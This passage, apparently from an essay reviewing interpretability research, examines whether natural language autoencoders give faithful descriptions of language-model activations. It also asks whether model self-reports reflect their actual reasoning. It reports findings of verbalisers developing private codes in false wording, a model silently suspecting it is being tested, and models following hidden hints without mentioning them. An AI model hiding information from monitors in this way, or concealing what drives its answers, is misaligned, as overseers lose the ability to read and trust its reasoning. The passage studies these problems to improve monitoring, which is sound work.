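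where $\bar h$ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs that average and 1 if it is always exactly right. The finished systems, for three of Anthropic's Claude models, reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable English or to relate to the activation's meaning. Some early runs produced garbled text while the score went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read each text. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from what it had learned. The summaries are guesses, and they act as a prior, as a street decoder's training photographs do. They affect how the descriptions sound and possibly what the descriptions claim, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues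 acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction, though it warns that explanations can be wrong. The more cautious technical paper reports that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain. Researchers also can't tell which part of an activation led to a given statement.

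Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. This has worked at least once on a real problem, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples that paired a translated question with an untranslated answer.

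### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction is the wrong kind of evidence for an explanation. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To bring the two close together, a description has to identify the activation, which means distinguishing it from others.
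3. A description can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.
4. An explanation is faithful only if the role it gives the activation is the role the activation actually plays in producing the output.
5. Therefore, a good score does not show that an explanation is faithful.

In one thought experiment, an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description mentions those words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to alter the rebuilt activation.

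This argument is the earlier one about pictures, applied to text, and place recognition provides a case in which step 3 is certain. Suppose we describe the embedding of the query that shows a tower and a river as "a tower beside a river, where the tower decided the match". In the earlier example, the tower decided the choice between $a$ and $b$ but not the choice between $a$ and $c$, yet the description gets the same score both times. No score that depends only on the embedding and the description can detect a mistake about the database.

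The argument is less conclusive for language models, because an activation may encode something about its own role. If a model has planned to end a line with "rabbit" and the activation encodes this plan, a description that names the wrong word should lead to the wrong reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept that words about an activation's role can change the reconstruction, but reply that the score depends on this change and not on whether the words are true. That is correct, but it doesn't establish how often a false claim fails to lower the score in practice.

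Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, although both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this order if the score measured closeness to the text's subject, since true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the text rather than the model's reasoning.

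### Changing one claim at a time

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor distinguishes true descriptions from false ones. For each activation, the test compared how close reconstructions from its own description and from rival descriptions came to the real activation. When the rivals described activations from other conversations, the reconstruction from the activation's own description was closer in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one claim made false, the reconstruction from the original description was closer only 60.2% of the time.

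That result has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%. The test covered only 35 cases and one published system. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true, and since such descriptions often contain false claims, some comparisons may have been between two false descriptions. But the two results differ greatly, and the test was easier than the task a reader faces, because the reconstructions could be compared with the real activation, which a person reading the description never sees.

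*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measures how much a reconstruction depends on each claim in the description. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from a published verbaliser's descriptions with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the description unchanged. The reconstructions were good overall, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 2.1% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05, and only 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02.

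Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds because the test often misses real dependence. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. But other results support the same conclusion. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words, so it depended on the general subject. Simple classifiers trained on the activations, called probes, were about three times less accurate at recovering specific facts than the general subject. Many of the details were apparently missing from the activation, and the verbaliser filled them in, as a street decoder fills in windows.

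A description can also have the opposite fault, where a false phrase matters a great deal to the reconstruction. Dingeto trained small systems on artificial stories whose facts he knew exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code that used false wording to carry real information. He detected the codes by giving the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor. Most of the reconstruction's dependence on the coded phrases disappeared, but its dependence on true claims remained.

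It is less clear whether larger systems develop such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording their descriptions, or translating them into French, reduced the recovered variance only slightly. Denamganaï found that a rewrite with the same meaning moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. Both results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence against one that depends on content. For example, if a system always mentioned a king to indicate a date, a faithful paraphrase would still mention the king.

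### Training the model so that claims can be checked

Dingeto's remedy is to train the language model itself. During its training, small additional classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count towards the penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{language}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}.$$

The model therefore learns to store those facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. Afterwards, Dingeto trains a new probe and uses it to check a verbaliser's claims.

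For models trained this way on the artificial stories, new verbalisers got the chosen facts right almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The method transferred only partly to Pythia-160M, a small but real language model. Its verbaliser got the chosen content right in about 45% of cases, compared with almost none for an ordinary copy of the model. The probe was more successful, scoring a random true claim above a random false one with probability 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary copy's probe. When an adversary wrote lies designed to keep the reconstruction score high, this probability was still 0.95, but it fell to 0.51, about chance, for the ordinary copy's probe.

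This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the system that wrote the description. But someone has to choose the facts before training, so it can't catch false claims about anything else. It also shows only that the model stores a fact, not that the model uses it. Dingeto says he is not measuring whether descriptions match the computation that follows.

### Editing a description to change behaviour

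The best defence of these descriptions comes from interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model usually completed the second with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote it to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the results. They then added this difference to the real activation, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

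$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. One weakness is that the edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely.

Another experiment avoids this problem. A prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to state that even numbers were penalised, and made the corresponding change to the activation. This made odd answers more common and had more effect than a random change. They take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about its reward. Šekrst and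 Geld reply that the activation might instead represent the instructions in the prompt, since a representation of those instructions would respond to the edit in the same way.

On either reading, the description implied that changing this information would change the answer, and that prediction could have failed. This is evidence of a causal role, though the original behaviour was fragile and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. But the evidence comes from running the edited model, and the reconstruction score could not have provided it.

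Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions follow changes to an activation. They added and subtracted the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to verbalisers for four language models. When they used the activations at the words themselves, the expected word, here "queen", appeared in 80% to 87% of descriptions. The subtracted word almost never appeared. The verbalisers had not been trained on such combinations, so this is strong evidence that their descriptions reflect what an activation contains and are not merely plausible. The test does not show what role that content plays in an answer.

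People most want these descriptions for questions that nothing else can answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases in one coding test, although the model never mentioned it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only reflected the prompts' artificial style would change in the same way. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because rewriting the prompts changes both their style and the grounds for suspicion.

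### Better descriptions and their limits

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of the activations at earlier words. They also added a short final stage of training in which another model checks the descriptions against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This stage substantially increased the share of true claims. When they applied this check throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong.

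They also found that the descriptions contained information the model could not easily report. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was better at naming an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself.

Some of their results support the critics. Performance on some tests, such as identifying the period when a book was written, improved early in training and then declined while the reconstructions kept improving. The descriptions can therefore become less useful even as the reconstruction score improves.

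Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether a description could reveal what caused the model's answer. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to work out from the description alone whether the mark had been responsible. Neither longer training nor the improvements to the method helped with this task. They cite a separate finding that such descriptions were no better than the text alone for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. Fleisher expects someone who understands a decision to be able to make predictions of this kind, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little of the information needed.

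### Asking a model which clues it used

A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, can name the city in a street photograph and list the clues that point to it. This requires no decoder and no access to the model's internal numbers. But the model generates the list too, and the list could either describe what produced the answer or be a justification that the model put together separately.

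Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. As Šekrst and Geld recount, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements, so they explain them from the context and from general beliefs about how such decisions are made. Someone who recognises Lisbon might mention the yellow trams because trams are a good reason to think of Lisbon, even if the slope of the street reminded them of it. A model that has learned from many descriptions of Lisbon could produce the same explanation in the same way.

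Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, which can't show what any particular person had access to. Later experiments on "choice blindness" avoid this objection. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had a separate record of each choice.

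Some self-reports can still be useful. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between people reporting what they attended to during a task and explaining why they reached a conclusion, which requires further inference. If the task is to say where a street photograph was taken, "there is a tram" is the first kind of statement and "I chose Lisbon because of the tram" is the second. A reader can confirm from the photograph alone that there is a tram, but not that it influenced the choice.

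Šekrst and Geld also describe experiments on the reasoning that language models write out before answering. Cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors often left the answer unchanged. When researchers put a misleading hint in the prompt, models followed the hint without mentioning it. Both kinds of experiment have direct counterparts in geolocation. If a model answers "Lisbon" and cites a Portuguese shop sign as its main clue, we can erase the sign, or add a Spanish one to the original photograph, and ask again.

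| Edit | New answer | New list of clues | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the Portuguese sign | Another city | Omits the sign | The answer depended on the sign, as stated |
| Erase the Portuguese sign | Lisbon | Omits the sign | The sign was not necessary |
| Erase the Portuguese sign | Lisbon | Still cites the sign | The list does not describe the photograph |
| Add a Spanish sign | Madrid | Cites the Spanish sign | The model used the new clue and reported it |
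| Add a Spanish sign | Madrid | Omits the Spanish sign | The model used a clue that it did not report |
| Add a Spanish sign | Lisbon | Cites the Spanish sign as the reason | The stated reason does not fit the answer |

The second row doesn't show that the original explanation was false, since the trams may have been enough on their own once the sign was gone. We would also need a control, as in the experiments of Durrieu and colleagues. If erasing a listed clue changes the answer no more often than erasing an unlisted object of similar size, the list doesn't help us find what the model relied on.

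The order of the output matters too. If the model names the city first, the list can't have contributed to that answer. If it lists the clues first, we can change "Portuguese sign" to "Spanish sign" in the list, keep the photograph the same, and let the model continue. If the answer doesn't change, that would suggest the model relied on the photograph more than on the written clue.

We could also run a version of the choice-blindness experiment by changing the model's recorded answer from "Lisbon" to "Porto" and asking it which clues led to that answer. If the model points out the mistake, it has some access to its earlier judgement, or can at least judge the photograph again. If it gives a fluent list of reasons for Porto, we should not trust its reasons for Lisbon either, unless edits to the photograph support them.
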